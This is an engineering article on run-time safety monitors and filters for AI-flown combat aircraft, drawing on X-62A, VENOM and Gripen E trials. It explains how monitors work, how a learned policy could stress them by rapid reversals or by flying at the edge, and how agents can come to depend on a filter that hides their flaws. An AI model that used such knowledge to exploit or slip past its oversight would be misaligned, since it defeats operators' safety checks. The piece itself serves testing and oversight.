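The monitor accepts a command only if the backup would still work afterwards. If the flight starts in a state from which the backup works and the predictions are accurate, the aircraft will still be in such a state whenever the monitor rejects a command. The aircraft therefore stays safe whatever the policy commands.

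Engineers can instead calculate the set of safe states before the flight, so that the monitor only has to check whether the next state is in it. This is faster in the air, but the calculation becomes intractable for complex aircraft and usually leaves out some safe states. Simulating the recovery during the flight avoids that calculation, but the predictions become less accurate further into the future.

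The system also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the policy may steer the aircraft straight back toward the limit, and control can switch back and forth many times a second. This switching, called chatter, can wear out the actuators. A latched system prevents it by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a set time passing or an operator giving approval.

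### Making the smallest change

A filtering design leaves the policy in partial control. It looks for the command closest to the one the policy wanted that still keeps the aircraft safe. To do this it needs a control barrier function, h, which measures the safety margin. h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. With u_policy for the policy's command and u for the command that reaches the aircraft, the filter solves

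minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², provided that dh/dt ≥ −αh

The condition limits how fast the margin can shrink. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 100 metres can shrink by at most 50 metres per second, and a margin of 10 metres by at most 5 metres per second. The aircraft can approach the limit, but more and more slowly. The margin h(t) is never less than h(0) · e^(−αt), which is always positive if the flight starts with a positive margin.

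*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem has an explicit solution when only one condition must be satisfied, so the flight computer can evaluate a formula instead of running a search.

| | Switching | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Abruptness | The command can jump from the policy's to the backup's, and may chatter | The command changes smoothly |
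| Performance | The policy keeps full control until the switch, then loses all of it | The policy keeps partial control close to the limit, but the filter may start acting earlier |
| Ease of proof | Engineers verify the monitor, the backup and the switch | Engineers must also find a valid h and show that the aircraft can always satisfy the condition |

Switching is easier to certify than filtering. The first edition of the ASTM F3269 standard used switching, and the second also allowed filters. Filtering is more attractive for air combat, where a full recovery manoeuvre can lose the fight and a small correction might not.

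Designers can combine the two and put a separate safeguard at each layer of the aircraft's software. One might keep the inner control loop stable, while another checks waypoints and a third checks the tasks assigned to the aircraft. This layering would suit a combat drone whose mission autonomy and flight autonomy come from different companies.

### An altitude floor in numbers

Suppose an aircraft at height z is sinking at w metres per second towards a floor at height z_f. If it can accelerate upwards at up to a, it needs w²/(2a) metres to stop sinking, just as a car needs a braking distance. The safety margin is the height that remains after subtracting this distance:

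h = z − z_f − w²/(2a)

The height changes at a rate of −w, and an upward acceleration u reduces the sink rate, so dw/dt = −u. The margin therefore changes at

dh/dt = −w + (w/a)u

Substituting this into dh/dt ≥ −αh and rearranging gives

u ≥ a(1 − αh/w)

If the policy commands less upward acceleration than this value, the filter raises the command to it, and otherwise leaves the command unchanged. The formula applies only while the aircraft is descending, because a climbing aircraft needs no braking distance.

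The braking term is necessary because with h = z − z_f alone, dh/dt would be −w, which does not contain the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The term also keeps the required acceleration realistic, since whenever h is zero or more, that acceleration never exceeds a.

For example, an aircraft might have a sink rate of 125 m/s (about 24,600 feet per minute), an available acceleration of 30 m/s² (about 3 g on top of the 1 g of level flight) and α = 0.5 per second. Its braking distance is 125²/60, or about 260 metres.

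| Height above the floor | Margin h | Upward acceleration the filter demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 740 m | None |
| 510 m | 250 m | None, but any lower and it begins to act |
| 400 m | 140 m | About 13 m/s² |
| 300 m | 40 m | About 25 m/s² |
| 260 m | 0 | The full 30 m/s² |

Each row assumes that the aircraft is still sinking at 125 m/s. In practice, the filter's earlier corrections would already have slowed it.

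The filter starts to act when h = w/α, which is 1/α seconds before the last possible moment. Here that is 2 seconds, slightly more than the 1.5 seconds Auto GCAS allows. Raising α to 0.67 would match the 1.5 seconds and delay the first correction until about 450 metres. The comparison is rough, because Auto GCAS pulls hard at once and this filter begins gently.

If the aircraft takes half a second to respond, it sinks another 62.5 metres in that time. The simplest fix is to raise the floor in the formula by that amount. When the aircraft is 400 metres above the real floor, the filter then requires an acceleration of about 21 m/s² instead of 13.

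Speed matters even more, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. In the 2016 dive, the F-16 lost height at an average of more than 900 feet per second (about 274 m/s). At that rate, the aircraft in this example would need about 1,250 metres to level off.

### The Guardrails flights

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe flights of a system called Guardrails on the X-62A, carried out with the Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights, including some in which the pilot deliberately flew at the limits.

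A human pilot, not a learned agent, gave the commands in these tests. The article presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both people and AI, but the flights support that claim only for people.

Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

Here h is the smallest margin along a simulated backup manoeuvre, and β sets how close to the limit the aircraft gets before the backup takes much control. The value of λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. If λ is 0.8 and the pilot commands a roll towards a boundary at 40 degrees per second while the backup commands a roll away from it at 10, the two commands cancel out (0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0) and the aircraft stops rolling.

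The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails predicted this turn with a model that had eight state variables, treated the aircraft as a point, and ignored wind and angle of attack. The blending formula avoids calculating the gradient of h, which would take too much computation for a model of this size.

The tests became progressively harder:

| Limit | What the pilot did | What happened |
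|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard, asking for much more than 4 g | Guardrails capped the command, but the measured load briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through each in turn | The aircraft stayed between them, with a mild up-and-down oscillation near the limits |
| Geofence (a boundary in the air) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll into it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed there |
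| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about five degrees nose down | The aircraft banked about 60 degrees and pulled up, until the pilot took over and ended the test |
| Geofence, floor and load limit | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test over ten minutes | The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and above the floor, again with slight load overshoots |

The load overshoots occurred because the guardrails, in a deliberate simplification, limited the commanded g instead of the g the aircraft experienced, and the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. Singletary and colleagues suggest a stricter command limit or a better actuator model.

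The oscillation came from a different choice, which was to blend the pilot's and the backup's commands gradually. As the pilot pushed towards the limit, λ rose and the backup steered the aircraft away, which lowered λ and gave the pilot more control again. A sharper blending function would have reduced the oscillation, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. Guardrails also began to act rather far from the floor, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests because the system did not control airspeed. The system also did not try to avoid other aircraft.

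These are good results for a first flight campaign, and a pilot trying to break a limit is a tougher test than one who drifts towards it. But 14 test points without a failure, even if random and independent, would only show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. The account also comes from the developers, and Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems.

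A learned policy could challenge the system in other ways, such as by reversing its commands faster than a person can or learning to fly for long periods right at the edge, where the oscillation appeared. The safety proof covers almost any source of commands, but only for the simplified model. Flights with a learned policy are still needed to see how the policy, the filter and the real actuators behave together.

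### A neural network behind a filter

In 2024, Molnar and colleagues tested a filter on a neural network's commands, but only in simulation. They had the network, which was trained by reinforcement learning to hold level flight at a given height, heading and speed, fly a detailed model of the X-62A derived from flight-test data. When they sent the simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, the filter changed the network's commands and the two aircraft avoided each other.

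The filter's model was much simpler than the simulated aircraft, so the result suggests that a simple model can be good enough. However, the result comes from one scenario, and the network's task was far easier than a dogfight. The filter also did not enforce the simulation's limits on angle of attack, speed, control-surface movement and several other quantities, any of which would have stopped the run if exceeded. The researchers tuned the filter's settings until the run stayed within those limits, which does not ensure that the aircraft would stay within them in other encounters. They call the test a first step and leave hardware trials for later.

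An earlier part of the study shows that a mathematically valid choice of h can produce absurd behaviour. One version of h contained the aircraft's position and velocity but not its bank angle. It worked well enough in a collision scenario, where it made the aircraft speed up and climb. At a geofence, it made the aircraft slow down and stop in mid-air, because the formula gave the filter no way to use roll, which an aeroplane needs to turn. When the researchers added the turn rate to h, the simulated aircraft banked away from the boundary as a pilot would.

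### How a filter can fail

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model. Suppose the aircraft in the altitude example can actually accelerate upwards at only 20 m/s², perhaps because it is carrying more weight than the model assumes. It then needs 391 metres to stop sinking, not 260. A switching system that waits until the aircraft is 260 metres above the floor will let it sink about 130 metres below the floor. Engineers can allow for this by assuming less upward acceleration than they expect, but the system will then usually intervene earlier than it needs to.

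Bad sensor data can make a safety system dangerous. If Auto GCAS acted on data from a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground, so its designers added integrity checks on hardware and software. A run-time assurance system can also check that each component is still sending signals and that the values are plausible. After a relevant failure, Auto GCAS stays off because a pilot is there to fly, but an uncrewed jet needs something else to take over safely.

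Limits can conflict. During one of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to avoid the geofence, with a load limit of 4 g. At that bank angle, the upward part of a 4 g pull is 4 × cos 75°, or about 1.04 g, which barely supports the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft had also been sinking quickly towards the floor, it could not have obeyed the geofence, floor and load limits together. A bank of 60 degrees would have left 1 g for climbing but made the turn wider.

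Designers handle conflicts between safety limits in two main ways. An integrated system searches for a manoeuvre that satisfies all the limits at once, but it costs more and takes longer to build. A modular system has a separate monitor for each limit and responds to the most urgent first, as a pilot would. It is easier to verify and upgrade, but it may cross a geofence to avoid the ground. That is usually the right choice, though not if the geofence separates the drone from an airliner. Before the flight, engineers should decide which limits take priority. Combining several barrier functions into one does not remove the conflict, since each may require a command that another forbids.

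A backup maneuver can also end somewhere unsafe. A monitor that looks ten seconds ahead may find no collision even though the aircraft is flying into a valley it will be unable to leave a second later. The recovery must therefore end in a condition the aircraft can safely maintain. A quadrotor can hover, but a jet has to keep moving. With the 8,200-foot turning radius from the earlier boundary example, a holding circle needs clear airspace more than 16,000 feet across. The Guardrails backup, a half-turn away from the boundary, works for a single geofence, but in a narrow box it might point the aircraft at the opposite boundary.

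If the backup controller fails to find a new recovery during flight, the aircraft can follow the last one the monitor checked. For a drone near other moving aircraft, that plan may go out of date within seconds, so the monitor has to account for their possible movements.

A more cautious system misses fewer dangers but intervenes needlessly more often. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. A drone operator might want a similar choice, but each setting would then need its own safety evidence.

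### When the filter hides a bad policy

A good filter can make a bad policy look competent. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents, some with run-time assurance active and some without, then tested them with it on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They used ten random seeds for each setup and ran 100 tests on each trained agent.

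These are the success rates for one training method with one switching design:

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training? | Safety system on | Safety system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The 2D docking agents trained without a penalty for interventions had learned to rely on the safety system. They succeeded in 92 percent of runs with it on but failed in most runs without it, so a team that tested them only with it on would have missed this dependence. Penalising interventions often helped but did not always prevent dependence. Results could also vary between agents with the same setup but different random seeds.

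Across all the experiments, the most reliable approach was to train without the safety system and penalise the agent for breaking the limits. If training had to be safe, the best choice was to keep the system on and penalise interventions. Developers who train combat policies in simulation can tolerate crashes, so they have good reason to start with the first approach. The agents were much smaller than a dogfighting network and their tasks were simpler, so the percentages will not apply to one. The results still support testing each candidate policy in simulation with and without the safety system.

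*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an extreme case from another pendulum experiment. In one variant, the agent could choose its control command but not how long to wait before the next one, and the safety system overrode the agent on 80.6 percent of steps. The pendulum's behaviour in that variant reflects the safety system more than the agent.

### Interventions as evidence

Engineers can't safely turn the safety system off during most flights, but they can tell from its log how much the policy depended on it. For every cycle, the log should contain the policy's command, the command that reached the aircraft, the remaining margin and the limit that caused any change. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the system is in control, how much it changes the commands, and whether it acts only near a limit.

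A simple count can mislead. Suppose two policies each fly 100 five-minute sorties with the same altitude filter:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 400 | 10 |
| Average length | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average change in upward acceleration | 1 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| Total time under correction | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Total correction (time × size) | 80 m/s | 800 m/s |

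Policy B had ten interventions, a fortieth as many as Policy A, but it needed ten times as much correction. Policy A seems to fly slightly too close to the floor and need small corrections, which a larger penalty in training might fix. Policy B usually stays clear of the floor but occasionally issues a command that could destroy the aircraft if uncorrected. Engineers should examine all ten of its interventions before it flies again.

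The team has to define what counts as an intervention before the trial. If chatter switches the backup on and off 25 times in a second, that probably counts as one event. In a blending system such as Guardrails, λ never quite reaches zero, so the system changes every command slightly. Engineers therefore need a threshold, such as a change of more than 0.1 g, and should use the same one for every policy they compare.

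Operators should also keep the filter's settings the same. In the altitude example, raising α from 0.5 to 1 makes the first correction come one second before the last possible moment instead of two. The filter would then probably intervene less often, even though the policy had not improved. The number of interventions also depends on the scenarios, since a policy flying at 20,000 feet will rarely trigger a filter that enforces a 5,000-foot floor.

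For the same reason, an empty log may mean that the policy is good, that the flights were easy, or that the safety system wasn't working. Engineers can rule out the last possibility by sending a scripted command towards a limit, with plenty of room to recover, and checking that the system responds.

Engineers can check which interventions were necessary by starting a simulation from the aircraft's recorded state just before each one and letting the policy continue without the filter. If the simulated aircraft breaks the limit, the intervention was probably needed and counts against the policy. If it turns away in time, the filter acted too early. For Policy B, breaches in nine out of ten simulations would suggest that the policy is dangerous, while breaches in one out of ten would suggest that the filter is badly tuned.

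## Flying the trial

A flight trial brings the policy, its safety layer and a real aircraft together for the first time. Crews work up to it in small steps, so that when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, there are few possible causes and plenty of room to recover.

### From ground tests to the debrief

VENOM, an Air Force programme that converts ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them, followed the usual order of testing. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights* (2026), a report from the military news service DVIDS, describes simulation work going back to 2024 and months of ground tests on the engine, the new equipment and the instruments. In June 2026, pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida flew the modified jets to check that the aircraft still worked properly. In July, they let an agent fly one for the first time.

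The June flights matter for diagnosis. If a mislabelled sensor channel in a modified jet first causes trouble while the agent is engaged, engineers can't easily tell whether the aircraft or the policy is at fault. Engineers can rule out many aircraft faults if a pilot has already flown the jet with the agent off.

According to DARPA (2026), the VENOM equipment connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control. That switch deserves more ground testing than anything else in the cockpit. It has to work when the agent sends ordinary commands, when the agent commands full deflection of every control, and when the agent's computer has frozen.

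The best public account of a trial flight comes from HAVE REMY, a 2025 project in which Test Pilot School students worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, described the procedure to Aerospace America. A crew of two took off manually in the X-62A, then chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet connected to the aircraft and pressed "go". The agent flew until it had dodged the simulated missile, taken a hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back the controls and either landed or set up another run.

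Each run is a test point, with a planned start, a task and a planned end. Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points in the project, and Aerospace America reports about half a dozen flights, so the crews probably flew 15 or 20 test points per flight. Short runs suit a learned policy because engineers can simulate each run from the same starting conditions beforehand and compare the simulation with the flight.

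Crews fly the least demanding test points first and change as little as possible between one and the next. A team testing an interception might start with a simulated target, then use a real aircraft flying straight, then let it turn, and only then reduce the minimum permitted distance between the two aircraft. If the agent misbehaves when the real target first turns, the team can start by examining how it responded to the turn. Had the team also reduced the distance that day, it would have to work out which change caused the problem.

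Everyone also has to know when to stop. In American practice combat, any pilot can call "knock it off", and all the aircraft then stop fighting. A crew testing a learned agent needs additional criteria for making the call, such as a gap in the recorded data or a manoeuvre well outside what the simulator predicted, even if the aircraft is still within its limits. The team should write these criteria down before take-off, because it is hard to agree on thresholds during a 5 g manoeuvre.

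The safety pilot has the most difficult judgement to make, which is when to take over. Most pilots will rightly lean towards early, because an early takeover only wastes a test point while a late one may lose the aircraft. The log should therefore record whether the agent broke a limit, the pilot feared that it would, or something unrelated came up, such as low fuel. Engineers can then let the agent continue in simulation from the moment of a precautionary takeover, as they do with interventions by the safety layer.

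A safety pilot's attention can also drift if an agent behaves well for hours. Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the first X-62A dogfights, studied the related problem of whether pilots trust an agent. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa, in which cockpit sensors measured pilots' physical responses for clues. Those pilots were meant to manage a wider battle while the agent fought, whereas a safety pilot should keep watching the agent even when there is nothing to do.

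After landing, the team compares the flight with the prediction. Lockheed Martin says HAVE REMY's engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in the air, then write and test an update within hours. The company also tried algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its simulated behaviour. It has published no figures for either method, so outsiders can't judge how close the match was.

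Even if the aircraft broke no limit, the team should compare its behavior with the simulator's prediction before moving to the next test point. Suppose the minimum permitted distance is 2,000 feet, and the simulator predicted a closest approach of 3,000 feet but the aircraft came within 2,200. If the next test point has a predicted closest approach of 2,500 feet, the same 800-foot error would bring the aircraft within 1,700 feet. The team should find the cause of the error before flying that point. If engineers retrain the policy to fix the problem, the new version should repeat some of the milder test points first.

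### The X-62A campaign

ACE began in 2019 with dogfighting as its test problem. Its planners had intended to fly the agents on small aircraft after the AlphaDogfight contest, but they went straight to the X-62A, which DARPA says saved a year or more. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Kohler that dogfighting was "the problem to solve so we could start testing" autonomous systems in the air.

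The first agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, flew in December 2022. FlightGlobal reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, which also included agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours under an agent's control. If that total covers the same 12 flights, the average is nearly an hour and a half per flight.

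The opponents and weapons were simulated, so an agent could completely misjudge a pass without endangering anyone outside the X-62A. The two pilots on board switched between agents during a flight, which let them compare several under similar conditions.

Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, said the team had no major problems but did see "some differences compared to simulation-based results". As he said, this was to be expected, but neither he nor DARPA has said what the differences were. They could include a slightly slower roll or a tendency to drift towards a limit, which would have very different implications for the next flight.

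The team changed the software quickly. Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* says the AI was retrained daily, and engineers updated the flight control laws overnight and had the aircraft ready to fly the next morning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team could load a revised agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and could sometimes load one after take-off.

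This was a good way to develop agents, but it makes the flights harder to use as evidence. The 100,000 lines were presumably in the software around the agents, including the safety algorithms, since a network's weights are numbers, not code. The agents and this software were both changing, so a flight without problems one day was only partial evidence about the version that flew the next.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The trials lasted a couple of weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, then the school's deputy commandant, says in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) that the flights built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft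 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The order makes sense because the risk of collision rises at each step. When the agent defends, the crewed F-16 is behind it, so the human pilot can see it and control the distance. When the agent attacks, it controls the distance, but the jets are flying in roughly the same direction and close fairly slowly. When they fly nose to nose, their speeds add together and they close much faster.

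The 1,200 miles per hour is almost certainly the jets' combined closing speed, since fighters do not each fly that fast when turning hard against each other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's report that the jets flew "at Mach 2" is probably a loose version of the same figure. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, two jets 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have 1.1 seconds before impact.

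A safety pilot can't do much in 1.1 seconds. If the pilot needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem, disconnect the agent and begin a 7 g turn, and moving 500 feet sideways at 7 g takes about another 2.1 seconds, the aircraft close by some 6,300 feet in that time. The pilot would have to act when the other jet was more than a mile away, and at that distance a safe pass and a dangerous one can look much the same. The F-16 pilot could help by turning away too, but protection in a pass like this has to come mostly from the agent's training, the collision-avoidance software and the planned geometry.

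According to the Pentagon, formal verification methods were not yet available, so the team developed ways to train and test agents for compliance with flight limits, air and ground collision avoidance, and combat training rules. The combat training rules required clear avenues of fire, meaning that nobody else is in the way of a shot.

### What the campaign's record supports

Kohler reported that the safety pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the AI during the earlier flights either. According to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense, the aircraft also never violated human norms for safe flight.

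These claims from the people who ran the programme are consistent, but they don't include how often the automatic safety software changed a command. If it corrected the agent on every pass, the pilots would have had no reason to use the switch, and the aircraft would have stayed within the norms anyway.

The sources disagree about which flights the figure of 21 covers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents completed 21 missions before the dogfights began. The Pentagon counts 21 for the whole project between December 2022 and September 2023, and Kohler also gives 21 as a total. The official total is probably right, since it comes from a written statement and the magazine's figure comes from a reporter's account of a teleconference. But the Pentagon's period ends in the same month as the dogfights, so its figure could cover only the flights that led up to them. Nobody has published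 the number of dogfights, either as flights or as separate engagements. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) says that combat demonstrations were continuing in 2024, so the final total is larger.

Twenty-one flights is a small sample. Even if a single unchanged policy had flown all of them without a takeover, the zero-failure bound would only support a takeover rate below about 13 percent per flight. The agents changed from day to day, so the flights don't support even that bound for any one agent.

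Hefron said the results of the dogfights are classified, and officials told Breaking Defense only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron also argued, reasonably, that asking who won misses much of what the team tested. Still, without the results, there is no public evidence of how well the agents fought real aircraft.

In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that DARPA had briefed him on crewed and uncrewed combat and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether he meant flights or simulations. His qualification about the structure of the test is important because the AlphaDogfight rules strongly favoured head-on gun attacks.

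ACE showed that a test organisation could fly a learned agent under close supervision, but it did not make such agents certifiable. Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant at the time, said in the same 2024 briefing that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

### Missile evasion in HAVE REMY

The later X-62A projects each tested something the dogfights had not. HAVE REMY tested whether agents trained in simplified simulations with domain randomisation would behave the same way in flight as in simulation.

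Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents, and the best advanced through increasingly detailed simulations. In the last of these, the students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later experience in flight. At least five agents reached the aircraft in autumn 2025. Seeing an agent's usual escape turn in the simulator makes a safety pilot less likely to disconnect the agent needlessly and more likely to notice when the turn is different.

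The participants judged the project by whether behaviour carried over from simulation to flight. They did not count a missile hit as a failure, because in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have avoided it. All those who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the behaviour did carry over. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust", but nobody has published a measure of it, such as the average difference between the simulated and real flight paths.

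Wu said that the agents mostly flew manoeuvres he expected, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. Sometimes they flew manoeuvres that a fighter pilot would not recognise as missile evasion, including one turn that pushed the crew up out of their seats. By contrast, OJ Sanchez, who ran the Lockheed Martin division that built the agents, told reporters that the aircraft "responded in a tactically appropriate way". Both descriptions may be accurate, but Sanchez was describing a success to the press, and Wu was better placed to report the exceptions.

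Defense One (2026) also writes that the onboard AI detected the missile. The missile existed only in a simulation that fed data to the aircraft, so the flights tested the response to a warning, not the ability to detect a real missile.

### Live infrared data in HAVE HEAT

Until 2026 the X-62A's agents did not have to find targets themselves. Search wrote in May 2025 that the aircraft did not yet work with real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air combat. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers often replace sensor data with simulated data to test one problem at a time.

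HAVE HEAT removed that simplification in April 2026. The team fitted the X-62A with a Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks aircraft by their heat without emitting a signal. The pod tracked a real T-38 jet trainer and passed the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an intercept. After three months of integration and ground testing, the aircraft made 27 such intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

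Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the agents, concludes that its AI can "effectively and reliably" turn sensor data into action. "Effectively" is fair, but "reliably" needs the support of a failure rate, which can't be calculated because the company reports 27 completed intercepts without saying how many were attempted. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) repeats the figure, while the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no count.

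The most favourable assumption is that the agent made 27 attempts and completed all of them. The bound is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/27) ≈ 0.105

so the record would support a failure rate below about 10.5 percent. Other assumptions, just as compatible with what the company has published, give weaker results.

| If the record was | Failure rate it supports, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 27 independent attempts, no failures | Below about 10.5 percent of attempts |
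| 30 independent attempts, 3 failures | Below about 24 percent of attempts |
| 8 independent flights, no failures | Below about 31 percent of flights |

The last row may be the fairest, because three or four intercepts on the same flight are not really separate tests. They share the same weather, pod and target aircraft. If haze made the infrared picture poor one afternoon, it would affect every run on that flight.

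There is also no published definition of a completed intercept. The agent might have had to reach a certain distance and angle behind the T-38, or the crew might have judged it by eye. The T-38 was also a cooperative target, at least in that its crew was part of the test. HAVE HEAT still met its planners' goal of showing that an agent could fly on live sensor data. It closed the first gap that Search listed but not the harder ones.

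A second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, used the same aircraft that month. It put an outside developer's agent on board and tested stricter safety rules to keep an agent within the operator's limits. The safety test could be more useful to test crews than the intercepts, since the Guardrails flights of 2024 had tested such limits only against a human pilot. Kohler reports no results, so it is unclear whether the agent ever triggered the rules or what happened if it did.

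### The Gripen E flights

In Sweden, Saab wanted to know whether it could develop an agent, connect it to the Gripen E fighter and fly it in less than six months, using an ordinary production aircraft rather than a special test jet (Nilsson, 2025). Helsing, the German defence company that supplied the Centaur agent, says the work took less than six months from conception to flight (Helsing, 2025).

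The Centaur agent flew over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. The flights tested it in beyond-visual-range combat, in which pilots manoeuvre using sensor data and fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. Centaur controlled the jet's manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. The pilot could take back control at any time.

The third flight had the most demanding design. Saab (2025) describes a series of engagements against a real Gripen D in which the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle between the aircraft, and in some runs cut off the command-and-control data. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that a radar aircraft supplied both sides with extra targeting data. Cutting off outside data is a good test of whether an agent depends on information that an enemy could jam. Saab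 has not said how the cutoff affected Centaur's performance.

Fighting at long range made the flights safer in one respect, because a bad turn made tens of miles from the other jet takes much longer to become a collision risk than one made in a nose-to-nose pass at 2,000 feet. That extra time makes the safety pilot's switch a more credible protection, which may partly explain why a production aircraft was acceptable.

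The companies' claims go well beyond what three flights can show. Helsing says that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot and executive who flew with it, said it was "not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Neither company has released scores. Helsing's Antoine Bordes said that the agent in the third flight had the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience, gained in a few hours of computing. That figure measures how much the agent practised, not how well it flies. Even if all three flights were perfect, the zero-failure bound would only support a failure rate below 63 percent.

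The partners also describe the agent's origins differently. Helsing calls Centaur its own agent, while Saab's Peter Nilsson says the two companies developed it together, according to Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*. The difference matters because whoever investigates a strange manoeuvre will need the training records, and a supplier may hold them.

Saab then removed that dependence. In November 2026, it announced that it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again beyond visual range. Dagens PS's Swedish-language article *Saab* reports that the company developed the agents, training environments and tools itself, which Saab says gives it full control over how the agents work and how engineers verify them. Airforce Technology confirms that an agent controlled the aircraft during the trials but does not give the number of flights, describe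 the opponent or report any results.

Saab nevertheless expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Testing on that schedule is plausible, but operational use would require much more evidence than Saab has made public, though the company may have shown more to the Swedish authorities.

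### With nobody on board

All these trials had a pilot in the cockpit, and VENOM's will too. The X-62A usually carries two people, but DVIDS describes a VENOM test pilot taking off alone. A lone pilot has to watch the agent, the instruments and the sky at once.

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft has no cockpit, so the test team has to find another way to do each of the safety pilot's jobs.

| The safety pilot's job | What can replace it | How the replacement can fail |
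|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the agent | An override command from the ground | The command arrives late or not at all |
| Fly the recovery | A stored manoeuvre flown by the flight autonomy | The manoeuvre doesn't suit the situation |
| Watch for other aircraft | Reserved airspace, radar controllers and onboard sensors | Another aircraft enters the area unseen |
| Decide to go home | A lost-link plan stored before take-off | The plan assumes fuel or a clear route that the aircraft no longer has |

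A ground override is slower than a switch in the cockpit because the picture on the operator's screen and the command sent back each take time to travel. In the nose-to-nose example, the safety pilot had to act about 6,300 feet from the other jet. If the radio link adds one second in total, a ground operator would have to act at about 8,100 feet, with a poorer view. Close passes between an uncrewed jet and a crewed one therefore need an automatic safety layer that the team has thoroughly tested beforehand. The operator can deal with slower problems, such as an agent that drifts towards the edge of its area.

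The override also depends on the system that takes over, which in a combat drone would most naturally be the flight autonomy. That system must then fly the aircraft on its own. An autopilot fault caused the crash of a YFQ-42A in April 2026, so the flight autonomy needs its own step-by-step testing before anyone relies on it to take over from an agent.

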